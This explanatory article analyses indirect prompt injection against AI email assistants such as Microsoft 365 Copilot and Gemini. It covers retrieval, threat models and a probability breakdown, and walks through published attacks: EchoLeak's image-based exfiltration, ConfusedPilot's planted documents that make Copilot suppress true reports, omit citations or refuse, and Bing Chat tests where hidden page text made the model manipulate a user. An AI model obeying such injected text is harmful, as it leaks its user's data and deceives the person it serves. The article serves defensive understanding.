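# Security of AI Assistants That Summarise Email: What One Untrusted Sender Can Do to an Organisation

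## What does an email assistant read when it answers a question?

An email assistant is a product in which a language model answers questions about a person's mail or summarises it. The assistants that organisations buy usually search the person's files, chats and calendar as well, because the mailbox alone rarely contains the answer to a question about work. Anyone who knows a mailbox's address can send it a message, and the assistant that reads the message can also read internal documents that outsiders may not open. So a stranger can send the assistant text worded as an instruction. How much harm this does depends on what the assistant reads, how the model treats it, and what the product allows the model's output to do.

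### One request, step by step

Suppose a purchasing manager asks her assistant to "summarise what I need to know about the supplier contract". The contract was not in the model's training data, so the product has to find the relevant material and supply it with the question. This step is retrieval, and engineers call a system that uses it retrieval-augmented. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, retrieves material through Microsoft Graph, the common interface to an organisation's mail, files, chats and calendars. According to Microsoft's architecture documentation, Copilot takes the prompt, looks for related content through Graph, adds what it finds, and only then sends the enlarged prompt to the model.

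The search works in two ways at once. A keyword search looks for the words "supplier" and "contract". A semantic search compares meanings. It represents each piece of text as a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The product embeds the manager's question too and looks for stored text whose numbers are close to the question's. Microsoft's page on its semantic index gives the example of a user looking for an email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work. The index widens the search to include words the user didn't type, such as "elated" and "amazed". The product also uses signals about the user and the people she works with most to rank results.

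Retrieval systems commonly cut longer texts into chunks and embed each chunk separately, so an assistant may read only the termination clause of a forty-page contract. Microsoft does not publish how Copilot does this. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Ravia (2025) reported a successful attack on Copilot but had to assume that it searches by embeddings.

The best-ranked pieces go into the context, which is all the text the model reads for one answer. For the manager's request, the context might hold the vendor's standing instructions to the model, her question, two clauses from the contract, a chat where a colleague in the legal department calls the penalty clause weak, and three emails. Two of the emails are from the supplier, and the third is from somebody she has never written to, whose message also discusses supplier contracts.

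The model then writes its answer. Copilot queries Graph and the index again for post-processing and returns the text to the app, with a command for the app if the request calls for one. Finally, the app renders the answer, turning the model's plain text into headings, links and sometimes images. A link or an image can point to an outside server, and an app that fetches an image contacts that server without anyone clicking.

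### One opened message, or the whole mailbox

The manager could instead have asked for a summary of a single thread. Outlook has a Summarize button which, according to Microsoft's notice to administrators, summarises the current email thread. Microsoft extended it in 2025 to users without a paid Copilot licence. The user chooses the text in this case, so any hostile message in the thread is very likely to be in the assistant's context, though there may be little else there worth stealing.

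When a user asks a question about the whole mailbox, the assistant reads a hostile message only if its search selects that message from among thousands of others. If it does, the message may sit in the context alongside a contract, a chat from the legal team and whatever else the search returned. Google's privacy hub for Workspace, its office suite, describes administrative controls that distinguish between background searches and files the user chooses. An administrator can stop Google's assistant, Gemini, from searching Gmail or Drive in the background, but users can still ask about a document they have open or a file they link to in the prompt.

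Some features read email without being asked a question. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about Copilot in Outlook* describes one that reviews messages as they arrive, assigns each a priority and gives the reason for it. When that feature is on, a model can read a stranger's email before the worker does.

### What the products can read and do

What Microsoft 365 Copilot can read depends on the user's licence. (Microsoft began renaming the app Microsoft Copilot in August 2026.) Microsoft's *Chat with Copilot in Outlook* says that users without the paid add-on can ask about their inbox, calendar and meetings, and can have Copilot draft a message, flag mail, schedule a meeting or set an automatic reply. The add-on also gives Copilot access to chats and the organisation's wider data. Since August 2026 the apps have also labelled Copilot as Basic or Premium. According to Collab365's *Microsoft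 labels Copilot experiences as Basic or Premium*, Basic mainly uses the public web and content that the user supplies or has open, while Premium searches permitted mail, files and meetings by itself. The inbox is an exception for Basic, since Microsoft's Outlook page says that users without the add-on can ask about all of it.

Microsoft expanded what Copilot can do with email in two ways in 2026. It announced that from early May licensed users could draft, edit and send Outlook email without leaving the chat. Microsoft's security documentation states that a person must start or approve sending, so Copilot is not meant to email outsiders unprompted. Microsoft also scheduled Copilot Chat for shared and delegated mailboxes between May and June, although its Outlook questions page in February 2026 still described Copilot as limited to a user's primary mailbox. Companies often publish a shared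 mailbox's address on their website for invoices or complaints, so these mailboxes receive more mail from strangers than most.

Google's equivalent is Gemini in Workspace. An engine called Workspace Intelligence finds and ranks content across Gmail, Drive, Calendar and Chat and supplies it to the model. Help Net Security's *Google’s Workspace Intelligence promises privacy while running on your data* (2026) lists the same four sources and reports Google's claim that answers use only content the user is already allowed to view. In Gmail, the assistant can summarise a thread, draft replies, answer questions from earlier emails and Drive files, and read or create events on the user's primary calendar, according to Google's *Collaborate with Gemini in Gmail*.

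OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are separate from the mail suite and reach a mailbox through a connector. The user or an administrator links the account, and the mail provider issues a token with a stated set of permissions. Reading mail and sending mail can be separate permissions, so two workers may have given the same assistant different powers. Retrieval also works differently with a connector, because the model itself can write a search query, send it to the mail provider's search function, read the results and search again. As with an assistant built into the mail suite, text that other people wrote ends up in the model's context.

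### Whose permissions, and whose text

All of these products use delegated permissions, so the assistant can read all or part of what the user can read. According to Microsoft's security documentation, Copilot accesses resources on the user's behalf, and the search results are "security trimmed" to the user's permissions. Google makes the same commitment for Gemini. This prevents the assistant from, for example, answering a junior employee's question about salaries from a file she doesn't have permission to open.

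Microsoft also counts this restriction as a defence against injected instructions, because an attacker who steers the assistant can reach only what that user can reach. This is true, but the limit still leaves a lot exposed. The purchasing manager's permissions cover contracts, prices and internal complaints about suppliers, none of which the person who emailed her could open. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

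The permission check determines whether the manager may read an item, regardless of who wrote it. This matters less for most company data, because writing is restricted too. To add a document to an internal SharePoint folder, a person ordinarily needs an account and permission to edit there. Someone sending an email to the company needs neither, and a purchasing department that accepted mail only from known contacts would miss offers from new suppliers. Ravia notes that the attack on Copilot required only an email to the victim, which could come from any address.

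Providers filter the email that assistants draw on. Google's privacy white paper says that Gemini excludes content identified as spam, phishing or malware from its answers. This removes a good deal of crude mail, but the filter has to recognise the message, and a polite email about supplier contracts has few of the signs that spam filters look for.

Mail servers also check senders, using three standards. Under SPF (Sender Policy Framework), a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send mail for it, and the receiving server checks whether the connecting machine is on that list. Under DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending side signs the body and selected headers with a private key, and the receiver uses the domain's published public key to check whether the signed parts changed on the way. Both checks can pass for a domain other than the one the reader sees in the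 "From" line. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) therefore passes only if SPF or DKIM passed for a domain that matches the visible one. It also lets the domain's owner ask receivers to quarantine or reject mail that fails.

A pass shows the manager's mail server that the domain in the "From" line authorised the message. The standards don't check the sender's intent. An attacker can register a domain for a few dollars and set up all three standards correctly, or open an account with a large webmail provider whose mail already passes. If he has broken into the supplier's real mailbox, his messages pass as the supplier's own. The standards make it hard to impersonate the chief executive, but an attacker doesn't need to impersonate anyone to get his text into the model's context.

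### Instructions and data in one stream

Text in an email can direct the assistant because a language model takes in everything as a single sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. The product puts its standing instructions, the user's question and the retrieved emails into that sequence one after another, normally with markers to show where each part begins, but the markers are also tokens. Developers train models to give the vendor's instructions more weight than the contents of a document. This training helps, but it produces a learned tendency that can fail.

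Older software can separate commands from data more firmly. A program can send a database its command and a customer's name by separate routes, so the name cannot become a command however the customer spells it. The models in these products have no such second route. They also cannot ignore every sentence phrased as a request, because ordinary mail is full of requests. If an email says "Please confirm the revised price by Friday", the manager's summary should mention it. The assistant should report the request to her without carrying it out, and it has to infer this from the text itself.

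Prompt injection exploits this. In the direct form, the person using the model types text meant to override the developer's instructions. In the indirect form, an attacker places instructions in content that a model will later read while working for someone else. This attacker needs no account with the assistant and never sees what it displays.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named indirect prompt injection and published the first systematic study of it in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the user. Greshake and colleagues argued that once a product retrieves outside text, processing that text resembles running a stranger's code, and they listed email, web pages and code repositories as ways to deliver the attack.

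The researchers tested the idea on Bing Chat, then Microsoft's search assistant, which ran on GPT-4. A sidebar in the Edge browser let Bing Chat read the page that the user had open, so the researchers put instructions in invisible comments on pages stored on their own computers, which avoided planting anything on the public web. The model followed the instructions. In one session it answered a question about the weather, then drew the user into conversation, obtained his name and urged him to follow a link. The hidden instructions had told it to persuade the user without raising suspicion, but not how. In other tests it gave false summaries of search results or refused to use a particular newspaper. Bing Chat would end a session when a user typed a known type of forbidden prompt, but not when the same kind of prompt was in a page.

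The email tests used chat applications built on OpenAI's models, with a simulated web search, memory, address book, and functions to read and send mail. All the content was prepared in advance, and no request went to a real system. In these tests, an incoming message could make the assistant look up the user's contacts and send them the same message, which other assistants might then read.

Greshake and colleagues demonstrated these attacks but gave no success rates. They had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, so in 2023 it was still an inference that what worked on a mock mailbox would work on a commercial one. They reported that their prompts often worked on the first attempt, and they left the spelling mistakes in to show how little skill the attack took. Much more research has followed. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, selected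 116 papers on the security of such systems, 22 of them from the first four months of 2026.

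## Who is the attacker, and what has to go right for the attack?

Suppose the stranger who wrote to the purchasing manager works for a rival of her supplier and wants to know what price would make her switch. He has no account with her company and nobody inside to help him. He got her email address from a business card, and he can guess from her job title that she asks her assistant about contracts and deliveries.

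Security analysts call a description like this a threat model. It sets out what an attacker knows, can do and wants, so that they can judge a defence against that attacker. Chu sorts attackers by position, knowledge, goal and persistence. The stranger's position is external, because he has no access to the system but can put content where the system will read it. The lowest level of knowledge in Chu's scheme is "black-box", where the attacker sees only what goes into the system and what comes out. The stranger sees even less than that, because he knows what he sent but can't see the manager's questions, the vendor's standing instructions or the assistant's answer. If no data reaches him, he may therefore never learn why.

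The attacker can partly make up for this by testing his message beforehand. The assistants are commercial products, so he can buy a subscription, fill a mailbox with invented mail and revise his message until it works there. He learns how the product behaves this way, but not what the manager will ask it.

The attacker needs to send text and run a web server that logs every request it receives. The log can capture stolen data because a web address can carry data. If the assistant writes a contract price into the address of an image on that server and the app fetches the image, the price ends up in the log. The attacker can also wait, because a message that does nothing today stays in the mailbox until somebody deletes it.

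### What the attacker can gain

Most published attacks aim to steal data. According to Ravia, EchoLeak, the 2025 attack on Copilot, could leak anything in the model's context, including the chat history and whatever Copilot had fetched through Graph. An assistant that obeys an instruction to search again can expose data beyond what is already in its context. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) reports three more attacks on Copilot. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, they can reach email, documents and financial information that the victim has permission to access.

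The stranger might instead want to mislead the manager. A summary that gives the wrong termination date for her current contract could help him without any data leaving the company. Or he might want the assistant to take an action, such as sending a message in her name, if the product allows that. He could also try to make the assistant refuse her questions, so that it is useless to her.

### How much published studies let the attacker know

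Researchers often assume an attacker with more access or knowledge than a stranger has. In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) tested a fictitious banking assistant and assumed an attacker with white-box access (a full view of the system's internals) or knowledge of its retrieval system. They acknowledge that this is not typical of products in use. Their standard injected message also named the model and the customer. An outsider could often supply both names but would find it much harder to learn how the retrieval works.

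Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, ran a public contest in which 839 people tried to make a simulated email assistant send an unauthorised message. The organisers told contestants how retrieval worked and which defences they faced, but withheld the system prompt, the name of the email tool and the model's output. Contestants still had a large advantage, because they learned which stages each submission had passed and could fail without penalty. In the first phase, teams that eventually got past a text classifier made an average of 89 submissions before their first success, and teams that got past a language model acting as judge made 506, with a very wide spread in both cases. The contest therefore resembles the stranger testing his attack beforehand more than it resembles him sending his one message to the manager.

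*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who is closer to the stranger in most respects. He can plant a single email, cannot read the rest of the mailbox and can use the embedding model only through its public interface. However, he writes his email to match a particular question, and for their email tests the researchers generated ten likely questions from the user's own mail history, which an outsider couldn't read. The attacker also benefits from knowing which embedding model the product uses. When the researchers tuned text on one small open model and tested it on OpenAI's, it was retrieved for only about 10% of questions.

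An attacker could choose the email's topics by researching the target and guessing what she will ask the assistant. Ravia, whose team attacked the real product, judged that this would lead the assistant to retrieve the email relatively rarely. Success rates from studies that give the hostile text directly to the model don't account for the difficulty of getting the email retrieved.

### Four steps, multiplied

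To steal data from one recipient, the stranger has to get through four steps. It helps to fix a period, say a month, and give each step a probability:

- **Delivery (*d*)**: the email gets past the spam filter and into the mailbox that the assistant searches.
- **Retrieval (*r*)**: at least one of the manager's requests brings the email into the model's context.
- **Obedience (*c*, for compliance)**: the email gets past any filter for injected instructions, and the model does what it asks at least once.
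- **Exit (*x*)**: the assistant's output or action carries the data to the attacker.

Each probability assumes that the steps before it have succeeded. The chance of success against one recipient is then

*P* = *d* × *r* × *c* × *x*.

With invented values, the chance that one message succeeds is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.009, or slightly under one in a hundred. If the stranger wrote to a thousand people in the same situation, about 900 messages would arrive, 180 would reach a model, the model would follow the instructions in 18, and 9 would result in data being sent back to the stranger.

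The 0.2 for retrieval covers a month of questions, any of which could bring up the message. It may look generous, because Chang and colleagues found that hostile text with no special preparation was never retrieved for ordinary questions in their eleven test collections. But if each question had a 1% chance of retrieving the message, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 22 questions would retrieve it is 1 − 0.99²² ≈ 0.2.

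Results from the contest show why the probability of each step has to be conditional on the earlier steps. In the first phase, contestants made about 371,000 submissions, and 362,000 of these reached the model's context, partly because two of the four levels always put them there. The defences missed about 180,000. Of those, 7,200 made the assistant call its email tool, and 3,000 did so with the right recipient and content. Of the submissions that the defences caught, 19% triggered the tool, compared with 4% of those they missed. Text forceful enough to direct the model was evidently easier to spot. Multiplying the overall rate of evasion (about a half) by the overall rate of tool calls (about 11%) would therefore give nearly 6% for the two together, when the true figure was 2%.

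Fewer than 1% of submissions succeeded completely, but that rate includes every failed draft. About one team in six eventually succeeded against GPT-4o-mini with all the defences combined, at the level where contestants had to extract a figure from another email. The stranger would send the manager the draft that had worked in testing, so his chance at the obedience step could be much higher than the average over all his drafts.

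### Halving a factor, or removing it

Halving any one of the four factors halves the result, from 0.009 to 0.0045. Cutting obedience from 0.1 to 0.05 has the same effect as cutting exit from 0.5 to 0.25, so the company should start with whichever factor is easiest to halve. Delivery is hard to halve, because the company would have to stop half of the messages that now arrive, cutting it from 0.9 to 0.45, without also losing genuine offers from new suppliers.

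The stranger can also make up for a halved factor by writing to twice as many people, but he can't make up for a factor of zero. The theft fails if the assistant never reads mail from outside, or if nothing it produces can reach an outside server or person, however readily the model follows malicious instructions. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about these attacks, makes a similar point. He calls the combination of private data, malicious text and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta", and the theft can't happen without all three.

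Reducing *x* to zero is harder than it looks from the formula, because *x* covers every route out. If two independent routes each have a 0.3 chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, and closing one still leaves a 0.3 chance. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the ReLeak attacks used three different routes, any of which could work without the others.

Making one step impossible also stops only the attacks that depend on that step. Blocking every route to outside servers prevents data theft, but it doesn't stop an attacker from getting a false termination date into a summary, because the last step of that attack is the manager believing what she reads.

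### Phishing, malicious links and insiders

The manager's company already faces people who want its data, so the useful comparison is with what they can do without her assistant.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the victim does | What the attacker can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing | An email and usually a fake login page | Believes the message, clicks and types a password | Whatever the stolen account opens, until someone locks it |
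| One-click attack on the assistant | A flaw in the product and a link | Opens the link | What the assistant can find with the victim's permissions |
| Email with injected instructions | An email that the assistant retrieves, and a route out | Uses the assistant as usual | What is in the context, or what the assistant can be made to fetch |
| Malicious insider | A job and an account | Nothing | What the insider's own permissions allow |

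In ordinary phishing, the attacker has to persuade a person, who may become suspicious and report the message. A one-click attack needs much less from the victim. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes one in which the victim only had to open a link to a real Microsoft address. With an injected email, the manager may never look at the message, so training her to recognise suspicious mail gives little protection.

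The email itself costs the attacker almost nothing. Chang and colleagues paid as little as $0.21 per question to tune a message so that a commercial embedding model would retrieve it. Finding a way to get data out takes more work. Ravia describes "tedious digging" through Microsoft's services to find one that would pass data on to an outside server. Once Microsoft learns of such a route, it can close it for every customer, whereas a phisher can reuse the same fake login page idea for years. The search may be getting easier, though. The ReLeak team used AI agents to generate and test its malicious prompts.

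An insider needs none of this, because he can question the assistant directly and take the answer out himself. Delegated permissions should limit him to files he could already open, but companies often grant more access than they intend. In People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees*, Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity says he has seen many cases of AI agents revealing important information to employees who should not have had access to it. The insider does risk being identified through his account in the company's logs, which an outside sender avoids.

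The insider could also attack as the stranger does, by emailing a colleague who has wider permissions than he has. The assistant would be more likely to retrieve his email than the stranger's, because he knows which projects people are discussing and what they call them.

### What "zero-click" means

Ravia called EchoLeak the first known zero-click AI vulnerability, and Goldman (2025) reported it in *Fortune* as the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent. Security researchers had long used "zero-click" for attacks on phones that succeed as soon as a message arrives. For an email assistant, the term has a weaker meaning, which is that the victim only has to use the product as she normally would.

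Ravia's team first had Copilot display a link that would send data to the attacker if the user clicked it. They then replaced the link with an image, which the browser fetches automatically, so the data could leave without a click. Someone still had to ask Copilot a question that brought the email into its context.

Popular accounts sometimes leave out what has to happen for the attack to work. The United Nations University article *The Silent Threat Lurking in Microsoft 365 Copilot* opens with data already on its way to the attacker, although the reader has not clicked on anything or even read the email. Infosecurity Magazine is more exact about ReLeak. The victim doesn't have to open the email, click a link or approve anything, but the attack begins when Copilot processes the email "as part of a normal request".

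Official severity scores can differ on what counts as user interaction. For SearchLeak, Microsoft counted the victim's click and gave the attack a score of 6.5 out of 10, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails*. The National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of software flaws, lists the same attack as needing no interaction, with a score of 7.5.

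It still matters whether the manager makes a request. If she has a licence but never uses the assistant, *r* is zero for any attack that depends on her asking something. If she uses it all day, that condition is easy to meet, but the stranger can't choose when she asks or be sure that a valuable document will be in the context with his email.

Features that read mail in the background, such as Outlook's prioritising of new messages, remove even this condition. An attacker who wanted to steal data would still need a way to get it out, but this isn't necessary for a stranger who only wants his offer at the top of the recipient's inbox.

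## Which trust boundaries do these products assume, and where do they fail?

The stranger has no account at the manager's company, and her assistant works under rules about what it may read and where it may send data. Whether those rules stop him depends on where the trust boundaries lie. A trust boundary is a line at which a system has to check data or requests, because it trusts the two sides differently. People who sell and buy email assistants tend to rely on six assumptions about these lines:

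1. Only employees can query the assistant, so outsiders can't reach it.
2. The assistant reads only what its user may read, so nothing leaks.
3. Retrieved text is data and doesn't act as an instruction.
4. The vendor's own domains are safe destinations.
5. Sensitivity labels keep marked items away from the assistant.
6. The user will notice if something goes wrong.

Microsoft's documentation makes firm promises about permissions and labels. The company itself doubts that a model will reliably treat retrieved text as data.

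### Only employees can query the assistant

The stranger can't ask Copilot for the manager's contract prices, because Copilot takes questions only from people with an account in the company's tenant, which is its separate area within Microsoft's cloud. This restriction also stops him from seeing the answers, so he has to find some other way to get data out.

Limiting the assistant to employees controls who can type a question, but the model also reads whatever the search retrieves. As Ravia points out, EchoLeak worked even though only employees could use Copilot's interface. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) accepts that the risk exists whenever an attacker can control part of a model's input.

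These products also assume that every employee is trustworthy. RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *ConfusedPilot*, argue that vendors concentrate on attackers outside the company and neglect those inside. They tested Microsoft 365 Copilot with an invented company in which the attacker is a saleswoman. Without accessing the sales director's account, she puts a misleading document on a shared drive and waits for him to ask Copilot about sales.

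### The assistant reads only what the user may read

In its privacy documentation, Microsoft bases this promise on delegated permissions. Collab365's *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain* reports that the promise remained after an update in August 2026.

RoyChowdhury and colleagues found a timing gap in it. Copilot searches an index that holds a copy of each document's text and updates only periodically. After the saleswoman deleted her document, Copilot kept answering from it for a while, with a dead link. The researchers argue that the same delay could expose a confidential file that its owner had shared by mistake and withdrawn before anyone opened it. They ran these tests in 2024, and Microsoft may have shortened the delay since.

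Permissions are also often wider than anyone intended. Bargury, quoted by People Matters, says that companies built their permission systems for humans, assuming that enough friction would deter the overly curious. An assistant can take seconds to search everything its user is allowed to open.

Even with perfect permissions and an up-to-date index, the check would correctly let through both the supplier's contract and the stranger's email. It doesn't determine whose instructions the assistant should follow.

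### The confused deputy

This problem is much older than language models. The term "confused deputy" comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers there used a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The compiler recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so the company gave it permission to write there. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output.

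Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory as the statistics. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for his debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to that directory, found that it could, and let it overwrite the bills.

Hardy could find no faulty line in the compiler. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when the programmers wrote it, and became dangerous only when the company later gave the compiler permission to write in its own directory. The same thing can happen to an email assistant. A model that summarises one email can do little damage, but it can do more once the vendor connects it to an organisation's files, even if nobody changes the summariser.

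In Hardy's analysis, the compiler held authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and had no way to indicate which one it was using for a given file. Tymshare tried adding a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred a capability, a single token that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for his output file. He had none for the billing records, so he couldn't have directed the compiler to write to them.

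An email assistant is confused in a slightly different way. All its authority comes from the manager, but its directions can come from anyone whose text it reads. Capabilities would help if each of the model's requests carried the authority of the person who prompted that request. But once the manager's question, the contract and the stranger's email are in the same context, the model's output doesn't reliably show which of them prompted it, so software outside the model would have to keep track.

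### Confidentiality and integrity

Security engineers distinguish confidentiality, which concerns who may read something, from integrity, which concerns who may change it. For an assistant, integrity also covers who may influence its answers. Delegated permissions protect only confidentiality, so when a user asks when a contract ends, they don't ensure that the assistant takes the date from the contract rather than from a stranger's email.

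Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes software for building agents, released in May 2026, that labels each piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private. It uses separate labels because neither property implies the other. A company's published price list is public and reliable, while a complaint from an unknown customer may be private and wrong.

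Companies use write permissions to protect the integrity of their files, and these still prevent the stranger from editing the contract when the manager uses an assistant. But the summary she requested is a new text, and everyone whose text is in the assistant's context has contributed to it. The assistant can therefore give her a false account of the contract even though the file hasn't changed.

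### Retrieved text is data, not instruction

Microsoft doesn't promise that its models keep to this. It calls indirect prompt injection an "inherent risk" of how current language models work. One of its defences, Spotlighting, marks outside text so that the model can recognise it. The product can put a random delimiter around the text, insert a special character between its words, or encode all of it, and it tells the model to ignore any instructions in the text. Microsoft calls this defence probabilistic, meaning that it lowers the chance of an attack succeeding without ruling it out.

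The ConfusedPilot tests show unusually clearly how retrieved text can act as an instruction, because the researchers first tried an attack that contained no instruction. A regional manager had written a true report of rising sales, and the saleswoman wrote a false report of falling sales. When the director asked about sales, Copilot described both reports, named their authors and linked to each. The director would have seen the contradiction and could have asked the saleswoman about it.

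The researchers then added a sentence to the false report claiming that it took precedence over all other documents, and Copilot described only that report. The sentence had the same effect at the beginning, middle or end. When they added another sentence asking for the document not to be cited, Copilot left out the link as well. When they added a statement that the contents were confidential, Copilot refused to discuss the subject, so the director couldn't get the true figures from it either.

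The answers printed in the paper combine the true report's revenue with the false report's percentage falls, and the paper doesn't explain why. Either Copilot blended the two documents or the researchers made a copying mistake. In both cases the true report no longer appeared in the answer's list of sources, and the director would have read that sales were falling.

The attacker in these tests could write to a shared drive, which the stranger can't do. The stranger's email would also have to compete with far more material in a busy mailbox. But emails and shared documents enter the context in the same way, and the mechanism doesn't depend on the author being an employee.

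Ravia's team at Aim Labs gave what their email did to Copilot a more specific name, **LLM scope violation**. In such a violation, instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. Ravia compares this to Unix programs marked "suid" (set user ID), which run with the permissions of the account that owns them, whoever starts them. An ordinary user can change her own password this way, because the password program can write to a file that she can't edit. But if she can trick the program into doing something else, she may gain the administrator's powers. In Ravia's comparison, the email has the ordinary user's low privileges and the language model is the privileged program.

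The comparison describes the permissions well but makes the problem look easier than it is. A suid program does one job, and its programmers can check every line, whereas a language model will attempt almost anything that a sentence describes. The condition about consent is also hard to apply. If the manager's existing supplier writes "please confirm the price in our current contract", he too is asking for internal data, and she may well want her assistant to look it up and draft a reply.

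Willison doubts that the pattern is new or needs a name. He thinks prompt injection has always happened because models can't take into account where their tokens came from. Ravia defends the name on the grounds that programmers developed a specific protection against stack overflows after distinguishing them from other memory errors, and he hopes for something similar here. (Aim has built a product to detect scope violations, so it has an interest in the category.) Willison seems right about the cause, but the name is still useful for separating theft from other harms, because an email that gets a false date into a summary needn't make the model use any trusted data.

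### The vendor's own domains are safe destinations

An assistant that displays links and images needs some limit on where they can point. Microsoft says in its security documentation that it removes unnecessary routes by which data could leave. One measure is a content security policy, a list of the servers from which the browser may load a web page's images. When Ravia's team examined Copilot's list, it had about thirty entries, most for Microsoft's own services.

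The list did stop the browser from contacting an unknown server directly. But a domain name only identifies who runs a server, not what the server will do with a request. SharePoint lets every customer have an address under a Microsoft domain, so an attacker who becomes a customer has an approved address too. A Microsoft Teams service would also fetch content from an outside address on request, which is how EchoLeak could pass data through Microsoft to the attacker.

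To make such a list safe, the vendor has to check that no service on it forwards requests to outsiders or gives them what it receives, and check again whenever a team adds a feature. The engineers who put Teams on the list may have made a reasonable decision about images, just as Hardy's colleagues did about statistics.

### Sensitivity labels keep marked items out

Companies can attach a sensitivity label, such as "confidential", to a file or an email. They can also write data loss prevention rules, which restrict what software may do with labelled items. Microsoft's documentation for administrators says Copilot honours these controls. The controls can be stricter than the user's permissions. For example, the manager might be allowed to open a file on planned redundancies while the company forbids Copilot to summarise it. An attacker who injects an instruction then has less to steal.

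This control failed in early 2026, when Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled confidential that were in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, even where companies had set up rules to prevent it. Microsoft blamed "a code issue". According to TechInformed, customers first reported the behaviour on 21 January, Microsoft began to roll out a fix in early February, and the fix had reached most affected environments by 20 February.

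The fault was narrower than some headlines suggested. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, Microsoft said that it affected user-written mail stored in those two folders in desktop Outlook. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that inboxes were unaffected, but presumes that Copilot could read whole threads in the two folders, including quoted incoming messages. TechInformed notes that public copies of the incident record don't show when the fault appeared, how many organisations it affected or how many emails Copilot processed.

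Microsoft also said that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see, and that its access controls and data protection policies "remained intact". The claim about access is plausible, since the users had written the emails themselves. But the label was meant to keep the text away from the model, and for at least several weeks it didn't. If an injected instruction had reached the model in that time, labelled mail could have been in the same context. Neither ITPro nor TechInformed reports that anyone exploited this.

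Microsoft attributes the failure to a bug in ordinary code, not to the model ignoring a confidential label. The code is supposed to exclude labelled items before they reach the model, and Microsoft could correct the bug for every customer. Melissa Ruzzi of the security firm AppOmni described the other problem when she told TechInformed that a confidential label "doesn't always mean the AI will follow that instruction".

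Even a working label protects only what somebody has labelled, and Collab365 reports that Microsoft's guidance lists exceptions for some outside data that reaches Copilot through agents and connectors. Labels also protect only confidentiality, so labelling a contract doesn't make the model any less likely to rely on what a stranger's email says.

### The user will notice

Microsoft advises users to apply their judgement to Copilot's answers and relies on them to approve emails before they go out. It says that asking for approval makes the product less convenient but can be very effective.

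User approval can work well when the screen shows what would do the damage. A manager about to send an email can see the recipient and the text. In the ConfusedPilot tests, Copilot showed the sales director two contradictory reports with their authors' names, which left him similarly well placed.

In the more serious attacks, the user has little to notice. A browser fetches images without asking her, and the injected text may be white on a white background or written in characters that don't display. Ravia's email also got Copilot to omit the email from the sources it mentioned. Ravia knew of no user behaviour or administrator setting that would have prevented the attack.

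A missing citation could itself be a warning. RoyChowdhury and colleagues consider a director who rejects every answer without a citation, and conclude that he would be safe from this trick but would find Copilot useless whenever someone tried it. Even when the citations are there, the manager can be sure that a summary of forty emails is right only by reading all forty, which is what she wanted the summary to save her from doing.

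### The lethal trifecta, and harms that need less

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) advises users to avoid any system that combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. This test is simpler than checking a product's trust boundaries one at a time. The manager's assistant handles both private data and untrusted content, so it passes only if it has no way to send data out.

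Willison puts this forward as a test for data theft, and there it holds up well. Other harms need fewer of the three elements:

| Harm | Private data | Untrusted content | A way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stranger obtains the contract prices | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| The assistant ranks his offer above rivals' confidential offers | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| The assistant sends malicious links to outside contacts in the manager's name | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
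| The assistant puts a confidential price in a reply by mistake | Needed | Not needed | Needed |
| The assistant sends malicious links to her colleagues | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |
| A summary gives a false termination date | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |
| The assistant refuses to discuss the contract | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |

Every pair of elements is therefore enough for some harm, and untrusted content can be enough by itself.

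Sending malicious links to colleagues requires the ability to act inside the company, which isn't part of the trifecta. Microsoft gives this attack as an example of an unintended action, and says the messages would pass the usual checks for forged senders because they come from the user's account. A company that applied only Willison's test might block every outside address but still leave the assistant free to write to all its staff.

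Data can also leak in very small amounts. Microsoft describes covert channels, in which the attacker learns something from whether the assistant uses a tool at all. If an assistant could accept meeting invitations by itself, an injected instruction might have it accept the attacker's invitation only if the contract ended this year. The attacker would learn whether it did from whether he received an ordinary acceptance. This is too slow for stealing documents, but one fact might be all he wants.

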